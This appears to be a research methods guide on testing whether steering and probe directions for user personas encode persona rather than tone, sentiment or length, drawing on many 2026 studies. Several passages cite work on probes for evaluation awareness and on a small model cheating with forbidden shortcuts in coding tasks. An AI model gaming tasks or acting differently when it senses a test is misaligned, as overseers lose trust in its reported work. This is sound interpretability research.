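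Writing both prompts in a pair from a shared template is a stricter way to keep their style the same. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* for the pairs they used to compute steering directions. Even so, steering one behaviour significantly changed another in between a third and a half of the combinations they tested. Much of this side effect followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse in general. Matching the prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a direction that affects only one behaviour.

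An even stricter method is to change only one phrase. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) puts "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" before the same question and estimates that the two activations are about 95% the same. Clark reasons that the remaining difference must contain whatever would make the model's answers diverge. But it also contains everything else the model associates with the word "dishonest".

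When two prompts differ by only one word, the direction may capture only that word. The risk is greatest when the swapped word comes last, as in the pairs from *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". A researcher who reads the last token of these prompts is reading the swapped word. Ending both prompts with the same question helps, but the tokens after the swapped word still carry information about it.

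One way to deal with this is to express the persona without the obvious words, as the sentences about test drives do. *AutoLexSteer* applies a similar rule to lists of clues for a target word and a related word. The two lists can't use either word or a simple variant of it, and they must share two or three clues and be similar in style, length and difficulty.

The other way is to balance the words across templates. The suspicious user writes "I know my colleague's salary and plan to reveal it", and the trusted user writes "hide" instead of "reveal". Averaging this pair with the car pair, where the suspicious user is the one who hides, cancels the contributions of "hide" and "reveal", as long as they are about the same size in both templates.

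Matching prompts very closely or forcing combinations can also make them read unnaturally. For example, few people who plan to hide a car's faults would tell a chatbot. Haq and Saldías tried to change only the grammar needed to signal a dialect and checked their wording against linguistic guidelines, but they acknowledge that the results may not capture the full range of native usage. Their instruction in African American English is also more than twice as long as the standard one and adds an appeal for help. Devbunova found that some everyday messages could not sensibly become benchmark questions and rewrote only the compatible ones, which narrows the range of messages in the set.

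The crossed formulas give some protection against unnatural combinations. If the model represents curt trusted users and polite suspicious users as equally odd, the oddness adds the same amount to both groups. It therefore cancels from both the persona effect and the tone effect, and appears only in the interaction.

### Auditing the finished set

Human raters should see the prompts in random order and without labels. They can rate each one for politeness, sentiment and naturalness. They can also use the three categories in the *Let Them Down Easy!* annotator guide to judge whether the user's purpose is benign, ambiguous or malicious. The prompts for trusted and suspicious users should differ in judged purpose but not in rated politeness.

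Raters may find the dishonest seller less polite only because they disapprove of the plan. A second group can rate the prompts with the identity statement removed to see whether the remaining text differs in politeness.

The researcher should also remove the identity statement before testing the wording-only classifier. On complete prompts from one template, the classifier will identify the persona perfectly from "hide" and "reveal", so its accuracy doesn't show whether the other wording differs. Without the identity statement, accuracy should fall to 50%. With 400 test prompts, anything from about 45% to 55% is consistent with chance. Strict templates pass automatically because the remaining text is identical, so this check is most useful for prompts that a language model has rewritten as a whole.

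Researchers should also train a classifier on length alone and check which words the full classifier relies on. Noël did both for 400 prompts that several studies had used to score probes for evaluation awareness. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full classifier, trained on counts of each word, scored 0.993, while the length classifier scored 0.595. The most informative words included "choice" for one group of prompts and "write" and "message" for the other, which suggested that the two groups differed in format. On a set of harmful and harmless instructions, the full classifier also scored 0.993, but the length classifier scored 0.799.

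Someone should also read a sample of the prompts for faults that the ratings and classifiers miss. Devbunova found that some multiple-choice rewrites still contained "Answer:" fields. The probe flagged 55–70% of the rewrites as tests before the cleanup and 94–95% after it, so the mistake had made the confound look smaller than it was.

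## How to test a finished direction for tone, sentiment and length

Even carefully written prompts can produce a direction that encodes style, and many published directions come from prompts that nobody matched for tone. Researchers can run five checks on a finished direction, whichever prompts it came from. Most of the recent examples concern other traits, such as sentiment and empathy, so most of the procedures apply to user personas but the numbers don't.

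### Score users whose tone and identity conflict

The most direct check is to score a new crossed set of prompts on the direction, then compute a persona gap and a tone gap. These gaps use the same formulas as the persona and tone effects, with scores in place of activations.

In the earlier two-number example, the direction (1, 2) has a persona gap of 1 and a tone gap of 4, so changing the tone moves the score four times as far as changing the persona. A persona gap near zero would be the strongest evidence against the claim that the direction encodes the user. If the tone gap is larger than the persona gap, the direction will misjudge users like the rude teacher.

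The check doesn't need many prompts. If each group has n independent prompts and its scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of either gap is σ/√n. On Braun's scale, where the example's persona gap is 0.4, 50 prompts per group and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a standard error of 0.07. This assumes that the prompts come from many templates, because prompts from the same template tend to have correlated errors.

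Devbunova's standard probe for evaluation awareness failed a check of this kind at every layer tested, so choosing a different layer would not have fixed it.

A tone gap could mean either that the direction contains a separate style component or that the model infers trust from tone. Adding an innocent explanation for the rudeness can help distinguish the two. The check covers only the features that the prompts vary, so a direction that passes the check for politeness may still fail it for sentiment or answer format.

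### Move from stated identities to implied ones

A direction built from sentences like "I am a nurse" may only detect such sentences. Researchers can test this by using it to score prompts that imply the same persona through vocabulary or details. They can also build a second direction from the implicit prompts and test it on the explicit ones. If each direction works only on the kind of prompt it was built from, it probably doesn't measure a general persona.

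Tonneau and colleagues measured how similarly different cues to a user's race changed a model's advice. For each question, they computed how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across questions. Two lists of names correlated at about 0.99, although they shared few names. Names and explicit statements correlated at 0.84, but dialect averaged only 0.49 with the other cues. Overall, different cues for the same race correlated at 0.66, while the same type of cue for two different races correlated at 0.98.

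The format of the cues may explain part of this pattern. Names and explicit statements both appeared in a "memory" note before the question, while dialect changed the wording of the question. The comparison without a cue had no note, so any effect of the note would show up for both races and make them look alike. The right advice also didn't depend on race, so even a fair model would respond similarly to both. In a persona study, researchers should take the difference between trusted and suspicious users within each type of cue before comparing the types, which cancels the effect of the format.

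The test prompts also need to differ from the original ones in more than their wording. For example, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a LessWrong post about the small model Gemma-2-2B, trained probes to predict whether the model would use a forbidden shortcut in a coding task. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.90 on new examples from conditions in the training data, but 0.49 to 0.52 on a condition left out of training, where 0.5 is chance. They had mostly learned to recognise the conditions, which had different rates of cheating. This is weak evidence on its own, since the post covers one model and LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing.

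Some directions still work on text from a different writer. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used sentences by GPT-4o to build a direction from casual to formal writing, then tested it on 20 pairs of sentences by a human writer. The direction ranked 18 pairs correctly, compared with an average of about 10 for random directions. Persona researchers could run the same kind of test with prompts from several people.

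Successful transfer doesn't rule out a confound that both sets share. If trusted users are more polite in both, a politeness direction will transfer well. Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the implied cue may have been too subtle for the model to detect. Asking the model about its user would show whether it did.

### Look for length and politeness effects inside each persona

Researchers can also correlate a direction's scores with each prompt's token count, politeness rating and sentiment rating. They should do this separately for trusted and suspicious users. If a direction encodes only persona but the trusted users happen to write longer prompts, its scores will correlate with length across the whole set but not among trusted users alone.

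*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) shows that an overall correlation can mislead. It examines a score computed from a model's attention heads and meant to track unfair answers. The model answered 60 questions under each of four instructions, including one to reply in one short sentence and one to explain in detail. Across all the answers, the score had a correlation of −0.758 with length, but within each instruction the correlation was positive. Instruction explained 64% of the variation in the score, while length explained 43%.

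A slope is more useful than a correlation because it lets researchers estimate how much of the difference between personas comes from style. With the direction (1, 2), each unit of politeness adds 2 to the score within either persona. The trusted users in the original prompts were 2 units more polite than the suspicious users, so politeness accounts for 4 of the 5 points between them. A result like this would be strong evidence against the view that the direction encodes the user.

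Length needs checking even when nobody varied it on purpose. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) audits responses written at five levels from cold to warm. The response at one end of the scale was longer than its counterpart at the other in 79.5% of cases, and the average difference was 7.7 words. Word count alone sorted responses into three levels with 48.3% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing if the levels were equally common.

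This check works only if style varies within each persona, so it suits natural messages better than strict templates. Noisy politeness ratings will make the slope look too small. A steep slope doesn't prove that style causes the score, because more polite users might also give better reasons for asking. Rewriting the same message in several tones removes that problem.

### Steer with style, control and random directions

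To claim that a persona direction changes a model's behaviour because of the persona, researchers need to compare it with other directions of the same length, at the same layer and strength:

- **Style-only directions**, such as the tone effect from a crossed set.
- **Negative-control directions**, such as the coffee direction that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used.
- **Random directions**, which test only whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

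If a politeness direction changes refusals about as much as the trust direction does, politeness is enough to explain the result. If a direction for an unrelated topic, such as coffee, does too, the method of building directions may be responsible. One negative control is too few, because its result could be due to chance. With 19, a persona direction that was no different from them would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

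#### Wrong targets and rival explanations

Du and colleagues compared steering toward a chosen tone with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. GPT-4o judged pairs of Llama outputs without labels showing which was which. The chosen tone's direction won 564 of 608 comparisons. That total combines all four alternatives, including the opposite tone, which is easy to beat. But even if all 44 ties and losses came from the wrong-tone comparisons, the chosen tone's direction would have won 108 of those 152, or 71%.

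A trust direction could mistakenly capture expertise, or trust in someone other than the user. Researchers should also check for unintended changes. Du and colleagues found that 150 of 152 steered outputs kept the positive or negative outcome the prompt asked for. Researchers studying personas could check in the same way whether steering made replies longer or more polite.

Another approach is to test a specific rival explanation. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a direction that made Gemma-2-9B use more analogies and raised an overall quality score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random directions of the same magnitude left the score unchanged. To test whether the direction just simplified the language, the researchers applied it to creative writing prompts that didn't call for analogies. The outputs contained more analogies and grew from 49 to 57 tokens. This is evidence for an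 analogy direction, but the added length doesn't rule out simpler language, since simple texts can be long.

#### Why a politeness direction is an imperfect control

Style directions can also contain other styles. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly or professional, and kept the replies similar in length. A judge compared each reply with a neutral one on all 13 styles. On the styles the instruction didn't mention, the styled reply's win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In everyday conversations, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models sound less professional.

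The effects weren't always symmetrical. Asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful. Adding a steering vector to correct a side effect moved the affected style by 19.2 points in the intended direction, but weakened the style the instruction asked for by 21.9 points.

These results concern the chatbot's style, not the user's, but they are a reason to use several style-only directions. If politeness doesn't reproduce a persona effect, warmth or formality still might. Researchers should also measure whether the politeness direction changes the model's assessment of its user, since politeness may not affect trust the way trust affects politeness.

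#### Controls for reading

Directions that researchers use only for scoring need controls too. Noël made meaningless directions from the same pairs of prompts by randomly choosing which prompt to subtract from the other in each pair. These shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for evaluation awareness. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published direction scored 0.190 above chance, while the shuffled ones averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout.

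Meaningless directions can score this well partly because the published method reports the best layer and counts a separation whichever group scores higher. The test prompts also differ so much in format that many directions separate them. A persona direction should therefore beat shuffled directions scored the same way, not just 50% accuracy.

#### What steering cannot identify

Passing all these comparisons doesn't prove that a direction represents the user. Braun found that different directions can steer about equally well, and *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same result from tests on two models and five traits.

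A direction that can change behaviour may also play little part in how the model normally behaves. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, found directions that changed how empathetic three chatbots' replies were. They then gave the chatbots personas, such as "a cynical person", which changed some empathy scores considerably. The empathy directions together accounted for only about 3% of the squared length of the resulting activation shifts. A low share is unsurprising, because personas change many things besides empathy, but the changes in empathy apparently came largely from outside these directions. The equivalent test for a trust direction is to measure how much of the activation shift between trusted and suspicious users lies along it.

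### Subtract the style direction and repeat the checks

*Orthogonalisation* removes the part of one direction that lies along another. For a persona direction **v** and a style direction **s**, the formula is:

**v′** = **v** − [(**v** · **s**) / (**s** · **s**)] × **s**

The dot means multiplying two directions number by number and adding the results. The new direction **v′** is at right angles to **s**, and its length is √(1 − cos²) times the length of **v**, where cos is the cosine similarity between **v** and **s**. A cosine of 0.6 leaves 0.8 of the length, and a cosine of 0.9 leaves 0.44. Researchers should scale **v′** back to the original length before steering, because a shorter vector usually has a weaker effect.

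They can then repeat the conflict test and the steering comparisons. If the persona gap or the effect on refusals disappears, the style component may have caused it. In the two-number example, removing the component of (1, 2) along a pure politeness direction, (0, 1), leaves (1, 0), which is exactly the persona part. This works only because the politeness direction is pure.

#### When subtraction removes the persona

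Suppose researchers estimate the politeness direction from data in which polite users are also more trustworthy, and get (0.5, 1). This points the same way as the persona direction (1, 2), so subtracting the persona direction's component along it leaves (0, 0). They would conclude that the persona direction was only politeness, although it contained a real persona part.

A less extreme mistake is harder to notice. If the estimated politeness direction is (0.25, 1), subtraction leaves about (0.47, −0.12). The result still mostly measures persona, but it now gives polite users lower scores than curt ones. For the same 2-unit difference in politeness, this tone gap is about half the size of the persona gap.

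The fix is to estimate the style direction from a crossed set, or from text in which the writer's trustworthiness doesn't vary. Even then, subtracting that direction will also remove any trust the model infers from politeness.

Ha and colleagues show how much of the overlap between directions can come from the data. They built separate directions for three aspects of empathy: acknowledging someone's feelings, interpreting their situation and asking questions to explore it. In one test on Llama, they balanced the examples so that those high and low on one aspect had the same scores on the other two. The cosine between the feelings and interpretation directions weakened from −0.395 to −0.124, and between the exploration and interpretation directions from −0.406 to −0.137. Each direction still increased its own aspect. This was a single run, but it suggests that balancing the prompts is better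 than subtracting the overlap afterwards.

They also removed from each direction the part it shared with the other two, then rescaled the result to the direction's original norm. The table shows the results on Llama.

| Direction | Length left before rescaling | Steering effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging feelings | 95% | 131% |
| Exploring with questions | 89% | 84% |
| Interpreting the situation | 86% | 50% |

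The 131% reflects a rise from 0.080 to 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is small enough to treat as no loss. The interpretation direction kept 86% of its length but lost half its effect. Much of a trust direction's effect could therefore come from politeness even if the two directions overlap only moderately.

Subtracting each of two directions from the other causes a different problem. Their cosine changes from c to −c instead of becoming zero. Ha and colleagues found this kind of reversal on Llama, where one cosine went from −0.45 to +0.45. To avoid this, a persona researcher should subtract style from persona and leave the style direction unchanged.

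#### When subtraction leaves style behind

Subtracting one style direction is not enough if style occupies several. Suppose an activation has three numbers, for persona, politeness and formality, and the extracted persona direction is (1, 2, 2). Subtracting the politeness component leaves (1, 0, 2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with formality and only 0.45 with persona.

Subtracting the styles one at a time can also bring back a style already removed. For example, if the formality direction is (0, 1, 1), which overlaps with politeness, subtracting it from (1, 0, 2) gives (1, −1, 1), which contains politeness again with the opposite sign. Researchers can avoid this by removing all the style directions at once with a least-squares fit, as Ha and colleagues did for empathy.

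Du and colleagues measured how much can be missed by removing a single sentiment direction. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted the average activation for the bad outcomes from the average for the good ones to get a shared sentiment direction. This direction closely matched the average difference for new events, with a cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 across three models. But removing it from the difference vector for an individual event typically left 83% to 91% of that vector's length.

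What remained still varied systematically with tone. The best single direction captured 76% to 82% of the variation between the four tones' averages, and the best two captured 92% to 95%. Removing three dimensions, the most along which four averages can differ, reduced a combined measure of tone in new examples to between 46% and 54% of its original value. Removing three random dimensions barely changed it. Part of the remaining score reflects chance, because the measure includes accuracy at identifying the tone, and guessing is sometimes right. Still, removing one sentiment or politeness direction could easily leave tone in a persona direction.

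#### When style returns during steering

*Emotion steering moves cheat* also reports a direction for *authorisation*, built from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents that acted with or without permission. With its calm component removed, this direction had a cosine of exactly zero with the calm direction. Steering with it still changed how often Gemma cheated on the coding task, by 18 points in one version and 32 in another. But it also made the replies calmer. Their activations moved 3.4 units along the calm direction and 7.2 along the authorisation direction.

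Steering with a direction can therefore change a style even when the direction is at right angles to that style's direction. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) similarly distinguishes vectors with independent effects from vectors that are geometrically independent, and claims only independent effects for its own. The researcher who removed the refusal component from a trust direction found much the same effects as before, but refusal may still have played a part for the same reason.

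A third version of the authorisation direction used 50 pairs of stories matched for emotional tone. It changed cheating by 3 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +17. The author suspects that the strict matching removed the authorisation signal. Emotional tone may instead have caused the earlier effects, or 50 pairs may have been too few. A larger set of tone-matched pairs would help distinguish these explanations. The judge's cheating labels also agreed only moderately with another model's.

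### Which checks to run first

The table ranks the checks by how much a good result rules out.

| Rank | Check | What a good result rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflicting tone and identity | The direction encodes only the tones tested | The model infers trust partly from tone |
| 2 | Steering with style-only and control directions | Those styles, or the method, explain the whole effect | Another property has the same effect |
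| 3 | Transfer between stated and implied identity | The direction detects one kind of cue | Both sets share a confound |
| 4 | Orthogonalisation | The removed component explains the whole result | Other style components remain |
| 5 | Correlations inside each persona | Length or tone has a large, steady effect on scores | Style has a more complicated effect |

To claim that a direction encodes a user persona, researchers should at least run the conflict test and the transfer test, and check the direction's correlation with token count, which takes almost no extra work. The conflict test should vary politeness, sentiment and answer format, and the transfer test should use prompts in both tones for each persona. To claim that the persona changes refusals, researchers also need the steering comparisons, with at least one direction for each plausible style and several negative controls.

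Orthogonalisation is optional if the direction comes from a crossed set, because the persona-effect formula already separates persona from the average effect of tone. It is most useful for a published direction whose prompts nobody can rewrite.

Researchers should choose the layer and the passing thresholds before they see the results. Du and colleagues did this for their removal test. A model passed only if, in at least half of its layers, removing the tone dimensions had a larger effect than both the random and shuffled controls. Without such a rule, a researcher who tries 32 layers can report the one where the persona gap happens to be largest.
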